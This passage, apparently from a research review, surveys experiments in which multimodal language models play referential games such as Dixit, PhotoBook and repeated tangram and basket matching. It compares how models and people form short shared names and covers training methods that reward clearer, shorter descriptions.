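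The drawback of this design is that the game needs judges to score it, because there is no single correct choice. The best model judge agreed with people only 61% of the time on whether the first or last drawing was closer to the target, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The model judges were also more generous than people. However, the three human judges, who were among the paper's authors, agreed only moderately with each other, so the models don't account for all of the disagreement.

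All of these speakers do best by being as clear as possible, but in the card game Dixit a caption can be too clear. A storyteller writes a caption for one of their cards, each of the others adds a card that might fit, and everyone but the storyteller votes on which card was the original. The storyteller gets three points if some but not all of the voters choose correctly, and none otherwise. The other players compete for points too, so Dixit isn't a cooperative referential game.

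Suppose there are three guessers, and each finds the card with probability $p$, independently of the others. The storyteller scores with probability

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3,$$

which is 75% when $p$ is 1/2 but only 27% when $p$ is 0.9. A good storyteller therefore has to estimate what different listeners will make of a hint, which an ordinary referential game hardly tests.

In *Can They Dixit?*, Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025) had five models from 2024 play 20 games along with a player that chose at random. GPT-4o averaged 29.3 points, compared with 18.8 for Molmo 7B, the weakest model, and 8.9 for the random player. The five models finished in the same order as on two general leaderboards, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. With so few models and such large differences between them, the shared order is only weak evidence of what Dixit measures.

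The models' captions averaged 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) and mostly described the picture, as in "Child reaching for the moon". People averaged fewer than four tokens and preferred allusions such as "Rapunzel", which help only a listener who knows the story and makes the connection. In three games against the paper's three authors, GPT-4o mini averaged 22.0 points, behind two of them and just ahead of the third, who averaged 20.3.

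## Do models and their partners agree on shorter descriptions as they keep playing?

People who keep playing with the same images settle on short names for them, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students did with tangrams. Models often understand a human speaker's increasingly short descriptions better if they have read the earlier rounds, but left to themselves, they mostly keep writing long descriptions. Researchers disagree about whether two copies of a model agree on descriptions of their own.

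### Accuracy, length and overlap

Researchers follow accuracy, length and overlap from round to round. Length is the number of words in a description or in the whole conversation. Overlap is the share of a description's words that the pair had already used for the same item in the previous round. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Peter Zeng and colleagues count only content words, which include nouns and adjectives but not words like "the" and "with". If $W_i$ is the list of content words in round $i$, then

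$$\text{overlap}_i = \frac{|W_{i-1} \cap W_i|}{|W_i|}.$$

Other studies use the Jaccard index, which divides by all the different words in the two descriptions together:

$$J_i = \frac{|W_{i-1} \cap W_i|}{|W_{i-1} \cup W_i|}.$$

Suppose a speaker describes the same tangram in three rounds, and the listener gets it wrong only in the first.

| Round | Description | Accuracy | Words | Content words | Overlap | Jaccard index |
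|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a kneeling man holding a big square box" | 0% | 8 | 6 | – | – |
| 2 | "the kneeling man with the box" | 100% | 6 | 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% |
| 3 | "kneeling waiter" | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1/2 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |

In round 2 the speaker only drops words, so the overlap is 100%, but the Jaccard index falls because it counts dropped words as differences. Neither measure shows whether a pair is saving effort, because a speaker who repeated the first description word for word would score 100% on both. Overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the descriptions.

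### Following a partner without shortening

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested five models, the newest of them from early 2024, in repeated games with four similar photographs. When the models were speakers, GPT-4 played the listener. Hua and Artzi gave the speakers four sets of instructions, each more explicit than the last:

- With only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. Two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated their first descriptions.
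- With Grice's advice to say enough and no more, and a hint that the listener's needs might change, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their descriptions, though GPT-4 did so much less than people.
- When told to make their messages shorter and shorter, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did so, but they kept bringing in new words.
- When also told to reuse words from earlier messages and then stick with the shortest version, the same three models produced something like the human pattern.

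The models could therefore shorten and stabilise their descriptions, but only when the instructions explicitly described that result. People do this without being asked because talking takes effort. Models have no such incentive unless training adds one, as in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025).

The models played the listener, reading messages from 54 recorded games between people. With the whole history available, GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.9% in the first repetition to 91.2% in the last (chance was 25%). When it saw each message on its own, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8%. The later messages were evidently harder for an outsider to understand, but seeing the history made up for that.

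GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% in an easier version, where the images appeared only once and kept the same labels. But a model could do well in that version by associating certain words with the label "B", without using the photograph again. In the standard game, where the prompt grew to 96 images, IDEFICS started at 47% and fell to chance.

These tests had a recorded human on one side or GPT-4 as a fixed listener. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) instead let two copies of a model talk freely in PhotoBook, a game that Janosch Haber and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each player privately sees a set of photographs, three of them marked, and has to find out which of the marked ones the partner also has by chatting. Both players describe and guess, so there is no fixed speaker or single target. The photographs look alike and return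 in later rounds, which gives the players a reason to reuse their descriptions.

Imai and colleagues ran 50 three-round games with each model. Each player could earn one point per photograph, so a pair could score up to 18 points and would average 9 by guessing at random.

| Pair | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 5 |
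| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

People talked in many short turns, while the models described everything at length and then answered. All the pairs used fewer words by the third round, but people cut theirs far more. GPT-4o mini and Claude used more words in the second round than in the first. GPT-4.1's and Claude's scores declined over the game.

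Imai and colleagues also used an automatic score for how closely a description matches its photograph, and found that it was unrelated to success. People won the most points even though their descriptions matched the photographs least, as one would expect if pairs can rely on short names they have already agreed on.

GPT-4.1's score of 15.0 was also inflated because the models often announced their guesses and their partners copied them. Copying works when both players have the same correct answers, as they did in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more out of 6 in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference was less than 0.1. If those rounds had been no easier than the rest, GPT-4.1 would have averaged about 13.8, close to GPT-4o mini. Instructions that warned against revealing guesses reduced GPT-4.1's advantage in those rounds to 0.26 points.

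### Baskets with GPT-5.2

Two experiments from early 2026 paired stronger models with people and with each other. Their conclusions are the same for people, mostly the same for mixed pairs, and opposite for pairs of models.

In Zeng and colleagues' game, the same partners played four rounds in fixed roles, with twelve target baskets and free conversation. The matcher chose from 18 baskets, so a random arrangement would get 5.6% right. The model was GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest at the time. The researchers turned off its built-in reasoning to keep its replies quick, but instructed it to write a short analysis before each message.

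| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round | Average change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Below 80% | −1.1 points | −129 |

Only the human pairs became both more accurate and significantly less wordy. By the end, their accuracy was above 90%, and they were using names such as "scary rodent" that the matcher had helped create. The model pairs started out more accurate than the human pairs, but their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, three times as many as the human pairs, and 1,384 in the last.

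People guided by a model did steadily worse, partly because the model sometimes described the wrong basket or took the baskets in the wrong order. In one game, the human matcher asked several good questions about a hard pair of baskets and got it right twice. In the third round the model described a cat-shaped basket instead, and in the fourth it described one that the matcher had already placed. The model directors also used more and more new words for the same baskets.

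When a person directed, the model matcher lengthened the conversation by asking for unnecessary confirmation. One director adopted the model's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, but the model returned to "red eyes" in the final round. People rated human partners at about 4.7 out of 5 for adaptability and GPT-5.2 at 2.7.

### Tangrams with GPT-5

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave each pair ten tangrams and 50 turns, with each figure as the target once in each of five blocks. The partners swapped roles after every turn. On each turn, the director sent one description and the matcher made one choice, which had a 10% chance of being correct by guessing. Both partners then saw the target and the matcher's choice. The model was GPT-5, released in 2025, with reasoning set to low. Overlap in this table is the Jaccard index.

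| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap with previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 23% to 43% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 23% to 30% |

The model pairs improved quickly, reaching 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth, but their descriptions hardly got shorter. Their high overlap partly reflects this length, because replacing one word lowers the Jaccard index less in a long description. Replacing one word out of six lowers the index to 71%, while replacing one out of 56 lowers it only to 96%.

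Jones and colleagues also used another model to classify the descriptions and found that 68% of human descriptions relied on a likeness, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those in model pairs. The models tended to list triangles and diamonds and say where they were. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a name that the model then ignored. People and models generally repeated more of a description if it had worked the last time, but models directing people did not.

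Jones and colleagues then tested whether the mixed pairs failed only because of the model's style. They told GPT-5 to use likenesses, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them over the game. Its messages became about as long as a person's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human, up from 12%. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs, and overlap did not improve significantly. When two copies of GPT-5 played together with the same instructions, their descriptions were short and consistent, and their accuracy was high. Jones and colleagues had adjusted the instructions on games of this kind, so the result is not a fair test of how the copies would do in new games, but it shows that the model could use short names with a partner like itself.

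Their explanation is that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Follow-up games by Zeng and colleagues give this some support. GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 finished between 8% and 63%, lower than when it was paired with itself, but Zeng and colleagues ran at most two games of each kind.

### Why the model pairs behaved differently

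In both experiments, pairs of models did not shorten their descriptions unless told to. Accuracy fell by 16 points with baskets and rose by 43 points with tangrams, but the designs of the two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Baskets | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, built-in reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every turn |
| Conversation | Free | One description, one choice |
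| How the director knows the next target | Finds its place in a grid of twelve | The software marks it |
| Feedback | After a whole round | After each choice |
| Accuracy of model pairs at the start | 92% | 56% |

How the director finds the target probably matters a lot. GPT-5.2 lost points when it described the wrong basket, whereas a director whose software marks a single figure can't lose its place in a sequence. Part of the fall with baskets may therefore come from the director losing its place rather than from a failure to agree on names. Having the software mark one basket at a time could test this.

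Reasoning may matter too. Zeng and colleagues repeated the basket game with GPT-5.2's reasoning set to low, medium and high, and accuracy in the final round was 92%, 92% and 100%. As they point out, accuracy still did not rise steadily, but pairs that start at 92% or 100% have little room to improve, and the decline to 77% did not recur. This evidence is only suggestive because they ran just one or two games at each setting.

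The tangram pairs had much more room to improve, and their feedback was more useful. The matcher received the correct answer right after each choice, so when a nearly identical description came up in the next block, the matcher could use the earlier answer to choose the same figure. Swapping roles may also have helped, since each player could copy the other's descriptions.

The choice of pictures is a less likely explanation. *TRACE* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell with five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds of tangrams, but the model pairs formed no comparable conventions, so tangrams alone are evidently not enough to produce the rise that Jones and colleagues found.

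### Partners who never met

Even if two players use the same words, they may not have agreed on them. Two copies of GPT-5 learned from the same data, so they might describe a figure in the same way without ever having played together. To separate the two possibilities, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, built "pseudo-dyads", pairs of players who had each played the game but not with each other:

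1. Take a round in which pair A discusses a particular piece.
2. Find a round in which pair B discusses the same piece at nearly the same point in its own game, never more than two rounds earlier or later. If possible, the two rounds should also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Put the two rounds together and measure the overlap as if the players had been talking to each other.

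If one human pair calls a piece "the batman" and another calls it "arms-up guy", each name works for the pair that made it, but the two names have no words in common. A real pair should then show much more overlap than a pseudo-dyad. If the overlap comes only from the task and from habits that all the players share, real pairs and pseudo-dyads should score about the same.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues compared an existing collection of 42 spoken dialogues between people with a typed version of the game played by 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, with reasoning set to high. The board held 20 coloured tangram pieces, so a random guess had a 5% chance of being right, and the players swapped roles after each correct choice. People eventually found the piece in 99.8% of rounds and the agents in 95.0%. The agents failed mostly in later rounds.

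They then counted the turns that contained at least one expression shared by both players, ignoring very common words and treating close variants as the same. In real human pairs, about one turn in five did. The 21 human pseudo-dyads had only 14 shared expressions in total. For the agents, 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-dyads contained a shared expression, so a shared history made no detectable difference.

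The measure was not well suited to detecting an effect of common history, however. The agents averaged 59 words or pieces of words per turn, compared with 7 for people, and a long turn will nearly always contain a shared word. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each word has a 5% chance of being shared and that a common history doubles this to 10%. The share of seven-word turns with a shared word would rise noticeably, from 30% to 52%, but the share of 59-word turns would rise only from 95% to 99.8%.

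Wang, Mishra and colleagues also looked at how much shared material the players produced over the game, which this ceiling affects less. Real and pseudo-dyads of agents differed modestly in the middle rounds, while those of humans differed by a large amount. History may therefore have had a small effect on the agents.

The agents also had fewer chances to form agreements. Each game stopped as soon as a player revealed one of the letter codes that identified the pieces, so a piece came up only 1.7 times on average in the agents' games, compared with 3.9 in the human ones. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because people's descriptions of a piece fell from 29 words at its first appearance to 15 at its second, while the agents' went from 72 to 69.

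### Were the tangram agreements real?

Jones and colleagues concluded that their model pairs formed genuine conventions. The pseudo-dyad study showed that copies of GPT-5 can overlap almost completely without having interacted, so high overlap is weak evidence for that claim.

The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the two copies learned something during the game. If they had described and understood the figures in the same way from the start, they would have done as well in the first block as in the last, but they got only 56% right at first. They also repeated more of a description after a success than after a failure.

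The models may still not have learned an agreement with a particular partner. The feedback let each player store a description with the correct figure, then win by repeating old descriptions and recognising them. Whether that counts as a convention depends partly on the definition. It would fit Lewis's account better if different model pairs ended up with different descriptions that worked equally well, as human pairs did when some called a figure "ghost" and others "angel". If all the pairs arrive at the same description, that description is closer to a shared habit than to a convention in Lewis's sense.

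Swapping partners before the final block would test whether the players' success depends on anything particular to their own pair. Each player would get a new partner that had seen the same figures just as often, but in another game. Accuracy that stayed near 99% would show that it doesn't, while a drop back towards 56% would show that the original pairs had developed something outsiders did not share. The pseudo-dyad study compares words after the fact, so it can't show whether the players would have understood each other.

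### Reading other people's games

Some evidence of this kind comes from tests of listening, in which models read transcripts of games between people that use names the models had no part in choosing. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 read 80 conversations recorded in 2001 by ten pairs of students. The students had matched pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds without a mistake. For each round, a model saw the transcript and 13 numbered pictures and had to list the ten targets in order, where chance accuracy was 7.7%.

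GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. The open models never averaged above 43%. People who overheard tangram games in Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment started at about 80% and reached about 90% by the fourth round. Nobody tested human overhearers on the dogs and baskets, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

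Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models did not improve consistently as they read more, which is fair for the group as a whole because several open models got worse. But when GPT-4o and Gemini started reading from the first round, they gained between 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points per round on both sets of pictures, compared with about three for Schober and Clark's overhearers. These two models lagged mainly because they understood less at the start.

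Part of their difficulty was keeping track of the conversation. Giving GPT-4o one object's description at a time, instead of a whole transcript, raised its first-round accuracy on dogs by 16 points, though the gain on baskets was small. Giving it all four transcripts at once lowered its fourth-round accuracy by 26 points on baskets and 20 on dogs. Telling it the correct answers after each round made no significant difference.

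Correct answers helped much more in Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, where each picture kept the same letter throughout. Four open models read messages from ten tangram games between groups of people. Each game had 12 figures, so chance accuracy was 8.3%. The models read the earlier messages with the right answers, then gave a probability for each letter. Their accuracy was the probability they gave the correct letter.

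The models did only slightly better than chance without any history. When they were given the earlier rounds of the same game, their accuracy quickly rose to about 80%, although Qwen 2.5 VL's fell again in later rounds. Accuracy was only 30–50% when the history came from other groups that had described the same figures, and it was also low when the history came from the right group but left out the figure in question.

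This comparison resembles the pseudo-dyad test, but here the source of the history made a large difference. The models could pick up the particular names that one group had developed, and were not just getting used to tangrams or relying on names that any group would choose. Models in the other experiments, however, seldom developed such short names themselves.

People who read the same games needed less help than the models. They did fairly well from the first round, and their accuracy stayed steady even when the messages came from a mix of different games. The comparison is unfair to people in later rounds, because they were told only whether they had been right, not which figure was correct. When a figure they had missed came up again, they got it right about half the time. Most of the models were given the correct answer and usually did better.

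When the letters stay fixed and the answers are known, a model can also match a new message to an old one without looking at the figures, as in Hua and Artzi's easiest game. Tan and colleagues tested for this by removing the pictures. All four models then started at or near chance, and most did worse overall, so the pictures had been helping them. But Llama 3.2 did better without pictures in most conditions, which suggests it had mainly been connecting the names with earlier messages rather than with the shapes.

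## Can playing the game make multimodal models communicate better?

Training on referential games has made models easier for people to understand. In one case it also taught a model to shorten its descriptions over repeated games with the same person, which models seldom do unless told to. Researchers have also reported gains outside the game, but mostly measured them with benchmarks or other models rather than with people.

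### Learning from a listener's guesses

Most of the training methods use some version of this loop:

1. The speaker model draws one or more descriptions of a target at random, according to its own probabilities.
2. A listener, either a person or another model, guesses the target from each description.
3. Software turns the guesses into a reward for each description, or into a preference for one description over another.
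4. It adjusts the speaker's weights to make the better descriptions more likely, usually with a limit on how far the speaker can move from its original language.

The networks of 2016 learned from similar feedback, but these speakers already know English when they start. Researchers often keep the listener fixed so that the two models cannot develop a private code. *Comprehension-guided referring expressions* (2017) was an early proposal to replace human listeners with a model.

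In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) had a small captioning network learn during the game. Each game used four similar photographs, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and each photograph was the target six times. After every round, six small training steps made the person's description more likely for the target and weakened its link to the other photographs. With 57 human speakers, the network's accuracy as a listener rose from 37% to 93%. The original network stayed only slightly above chance on the same messages, so the improvement did not come simply from people finding words it already understood.

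When the network was the speaker, it shortened its descriptions only if the researchers also trained it on the noun phrases in each successful description. "A living room filled with lots of furniture" then became "living room". When they replaced this training with a length penalty in simulations, the network cut words from the end of the caption until only "a living" remained.

*Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) placed two players at different points in a computer-generated room with three red balls, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time. The speaker saw the target ball in blue and had to describe where it was, but "on the left" could be wrong from the listener's position. Pairs of people succeeded in 87.6% of scenes. When models were the speakers and people the listeners, GPT-4o succeeded in 64.9% and LLaVA-1.5, an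 open model, in 55.7%.

Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on its own descriptions of 200 scenes, each with guesses from three people. A correct guess earned a reward of 1. A wrong guess was also useful, because it suggested that the description fitted the ball the listener chose better than the one the speaker meant. If $p(m \mid t)$ is the probability that the speaker gives to message $m$ when the target is $t$, and the listener chose $\hat{t}$ instead, the reward was

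$$R = p(m \mid \hat{t}) - p(m \mid t).$$

On new scenes, people using the trained model's descriptions found the target 69.3% of the time, up from 58.9% before training. They found it 67.1% of the time with GPT-4o's descriptions and 90.6% with human ones. The model's average description shrank from 61 tokens to 16, about the length of a human one, although length was not part of the reward. The model also referred to the listener's viewpoint more often.

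Training on LLaVA's own guesses instead of human ones worked nearly as well. In a smaller test with 195 scenes, people found 66.7% of targets with the model trained on LLaVA's guesses and 69.2% with the one trained on human guesses, a difference of about five scenes.

In the same year, Mustafa Omer Gul and Yoav Artzi coupled speaking and listening in *CoGen*, which used games with ten tangrams. According to Wright and Suhr's summary, successful descriptions earned positive rewards and unsuccessful ones negative. With coupling, the model can learn both roles from one game, since a human description that it interprets correctly is also an example of what to say about that figure.

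### Preferring the shortest description that works

Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues, in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker to adapt during play without changing its weights. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google that had not been trained to follow instructions. They ran simulated games between a speaker and a fixed listener. Each game had four images and 20 rounds, and every image was the target five times.

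In each round, the speaker drew four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed separately from each. The software then picked one of the four at random to become part of the game's history. If $V$ is the set of four descriptions, $|m|$ is the number of words in a description and $\hat{t}(m)$ is the listener's guess, the preferred description is

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m \in V,\; \hat{t}(m) = t} |m|,$$

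the shortest one that led to the target. The software paired it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess. If all four failed, the round produced no pairs.

Suppose the target is the surfing dog and the other three photographs also show dogs. The table compares this rule with two alternatives the researchers tested. For each description in the left column, the last three columns list the descriptions it beats under each rule.

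| Description | Words | Guess | Success and cost | Success alone | Cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog riding a surfboard on a wave" | 9 | Right | None | "dog" | None |
| "the dog on the surfboard" | 5 | Right | None | "dog" | The 9-word description |
| "surfing dog" | 2 | Right | All three others | "dog" | Both longer descriptions |
| "dog" | 1 | Wrong | None | None | All three others |

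The researchers trained the speaker on these pairs with identity preference optimization. For a preferred description $m^+$ and a rejected one $m^-$, this method minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(m^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^-)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the speaker's current probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probabilities before training. The loss reaches zero when the advantage of the preferred description has grown by a fixed amount, which depends on $\beta$. Beyond that point, making the preference stronger raises the loss again, so the speaker has a reason not to move too far from its original language.

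The rule compares only descriptions for the same round, so it doesn't directly require later messages to be shorter than earlier ones. Messages can still get shorter because the listener also sees the history. A two-word name for a tangram may fail in the first round but work after a longer description has introduced it. In one game with a person, the trained speaker included "with triangle tail" in an early description, then dropped it later and still succeeded.

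The researchers showed the listener the images again in a new order before each guess, to stop it from simply matching familiar phrases to their earlier labels.

### Shorter messages with human listeners

The researchers tested the speaker with human listeners on images it had not seen in training. The games again had four candidates (chance 25%) and 20 rounds, and the listener saw the right answer after each guess. The table shows how the games changed as the images reappeared.

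| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Games with the trained speaker | 63 | 60 |
| Reduction in message length | 41% | 29% |
| Increase in success | 15% or 16% | 27% |
| Faster responses by the fourth repetition | 52% | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase for photographs as 15%, but its introduction gives 16%. The results section shows the increase only in a chart, so it is unclear from the text which figure is correct. It is also unclear whether the increases are in percentage points.

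Each person also played with a comparison model. At the last repetition, people responded faster to the trained speaker than to one trained for success alone or to a Gemma model without this training. The Gemma model was the instruction-following version for photographs and the speaker's own starting model for tangrams. People would probably have sped up with any speaker as they became familiar with the images, but these differences suggest that the shorter messages also saved them time.

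However, the speaker trained for success alone was more accurate with people. It used much longer messages, and its accuracy did not improve during the game. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore trained their main speaker to balance accuracy against message length rather than maximize clarity. In a questionnaire, people who played with photographs did not clearly prefer this speaker to the other models.

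Human speakers also settled on short descriptions less consistently than the classic experiments suggest. Nine of the 30 who described photographs and six of the 12 who described tangrams kept changing their descriptions.

When the rule counted only success, messages grew 7% longer over the game, because a correct nine-word description was as good as a correct two-word one. When it counted only message length, messages became short but uninformative, and GPT-5 mini, playing the listener, scored close to chance on photographs. The researchers did not test this version of the speaker with people.

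They also trained Pixtral 12B with the full rule. Its messages to GPT-5 mini became about 13% shorter, going from 9.0 words to 7.7, so the method also worked on a second model, though the effect was smaller. The training used no recordings of people playing repeated games. For tangrams, though, they first had to train the image-processing part of Gemma on human descriptions, because the original model could not describe the figures distinctly.

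### Rewarding each word

The listener guesses only at the end, so whether the guess is right doesn't show which words helped. If a listener finds the right person after hearing "man in pink shirt with short brown hair, looking left", the usual reward goes equally to every word, even though the listener may have found him on hearing "pink". Wright and Suhr tried to divide the credit among the words by predicting where a listener would look.

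A copy of Molmo 7B learned to predict where a listener would be looking after each word of a description, using about 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to a description and searched a photograph for the object. Its predicted gaze path ended on the target for 84% of human descriptions in a validation set. A second copy of Molmo was then trained with REINFORCE to write descriptions, with rewards based on the first copy's gaze predictions.

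One of the rewards measures progress. If $g_i$ is the predicted point of gaze after word $i$ and $d(g_i, b)$ is its distance from the box $b$ around the target, the word earns

$$r_i = \frac{d(g_{i-1}, b) - d(g_i, b)}{d(g_0, b)}.$$

Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels from the target, moves to 60 pixels away at "man", stays there at "in" and reaches the target at "pink". The rewards for the three words are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Later words get no reward if the gaze stays on the target and a negative reward if they move it away.

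The table compares this reward with the others. People clicked on the photograph, while the model listener, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, drew a box. Therefore, neither task has a fixed chance level, and the two columns of scores are not directly comparable.

| What earned a reward | Average words | Found by people | Found by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 45.7% |
| Each word that moved the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 51.4% |
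| Words up to the first look at the target | 4.2 | 73.3% | 54.2% |
| Gaze on the target at any point | 9.5 | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaze on the target at the end | 11.0 | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| Correct final choice, without gaze | 18.1 | 86.0% | 61.9% |
| Human descriptions, for comparison | 3.4 | 92.5% | 89.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 15.4 to 4.0 words and a rise in success from 75.2% to 80.0%, but these results come from two different speakers. The speaker that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words.

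A speaker model that improves with a model listener may not improve with people. One speaker was trained with rewards for its words up to the moment the predicted gaze first reached the target. After training, Qwen as the listener found 8.5 percentage points more targets than before, but people found 1.9 points fewer. Wright and Suhr suspect that the reward counted false successes, because the gaze can cross the target by accident. For this speaker, the predicted gaze stayed on the target only 37% of the time after first reaching it.

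Much of the benefit may come from judging the description word by word, with or without gaze. The researchers also tried the progress reward with an ordinary copy of Molmo, which pointed to its best guess after each word. The speaker trained this way averaged 4.4 words, and people found 73.9% of its targets, close to the result with gaze. But it tended to insert extra spaces, sometimes in the middle of words, which disrupted the computer voice that read its descriptions aloud. The gaze-trained speaker also relied mostly on location, as people do, while the other models relied more on visual features.

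Simpler methods did well with the Qwen listener. Rewarding the correct final choice and slightly penalizing each token gave 61.1% success with an average of 9.5 words. Training on 1% of a collection of human descriptions, about 88 examples, gave 60.3% with an average of 3.3 words, better than any of the gaze rewards. Wright and Suhr did not test either of these speakers with people. The gaze method also did not transfer reliably to other models. With the progress reward, LLaVA-1.5's success with Qwen fell from 28.3% to 20.5%, perhaps because Wright and Suhr kept the settings they had chosen for Molmo.

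### Beyond the game

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained on ordinary conversation and used the game as a test, reversing the usual approach. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned more than once, and used these mentions to make about 21,000 preference pairs. For later mentions, the model learned to prefer the script's short wording to the full wording of the first mention. For first mentions, it learned the opposite, so that it would not use a short name before introducing the thing. The researchers also taught it to write a special marker before a repeated mention.

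The researchers tested the models in a text-only game with the names of four everyday objects (chance accuracy was 25%). The speaker had to describe the target without using its name, and GPT-4o mini played the listener. Over six repetitions, Gemma 2 9B shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama 3.1 8B by 14%, from 48 to 42. Without this training, models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Human speakers finished at 17 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5% who kept changing their descriptions.

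The habit also carried over to answering questions about documents. GPT-4o compared the repeated references of the trained and original Gemma models in 481 test cases. It judged the trained model's reference more concise in 121 cases and less concise in 45, and most of the rest were ties. Hua and colleagues found almost no change in the models' general abilities. Neither test measured whether people understood the trained models.

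Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement*, asked whether playing the game improves a model's understanding of images more generally. They used self-play between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. One copy, the guesser, saw four photographs and could ask up to three questions. The other saw only the target and answered. To filter out lucky guesses, they counted a game as a success only if the guesser chose correctly with the target in each of the four positions. Independent random guesses would pass this test about 0.4% of the time. They then trained the model to imitate its successful games.

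| Photographs in the training games | Success in games with the first collection | Success in games with the second collection | Yes-or-no questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 18.4% | 73.0% | 56.0% |
| First collection | 24.4% | 21.9% | 79.8% | 58.3% |
| Second collection | 25.6% | 23.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |

The questions came from a separate benchmark, so the improvement extended beyond familiar photographs. But this experiment did not test whether training on questions and answers from outside the game would have helped as much.

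A second experiment, with images of robot arms, did include that comparison. The model had to decide whether a robot had completed its task, such as opening a drawer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% before training to 69.5% after one round of games, compared with 67.0% when the model simply asked and answered its own questions. A second round raised accuracy to 73.0%. The improved players could produce better training games, which was not possible with the simpler method, although Konyushkova and colleagues report that further gains soon levelled off.

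No people played in either experiment. The researchers warn that two copies of a model might win by asking about the colours of particular pixels or by inventing a private vocabulary. Better answers on other benchmarks make it less likely that the model learned only such tricks, but they don't show that it learned to communicate more clearly.

*Personalizing MLLMs via Reinforced Multimodal Reference Game* (Das, Talon and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to recognising things that belong to a particular user. Describing someone's dog as "lying on the sofa" may be accurate for one photograph, but it doesn't help identify the dog in the park. A single model plays both speaker and listener, and the reward favours descriptions that fit different views of the same thing and exclude similar things. This discourages the model from relying on passing details of one photograph, much as giving players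 different photographs of the target was meant to do in the 2016 games. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on three personalization benchmarks.

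## Does winning the game show that a model's words are grounded?

Two players may be using a private vocabulary, which also limits what any win can show about grounding. If a listener beats chance, and only the message could have revealed the target, then the message carried information about the target. The words are therefore connected to the pictures in some way, but perhaps not as they are in English.

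### The players make the link themselves

One reason to think that winning shows grounding is that the listener picks out one thing rather than another because of a word. In Harnad's dictionary example, each entry leads only to more characters, whereas a word in the game leads to an object. When the players also invent the words, the game works without anyone outside it interpreting them.

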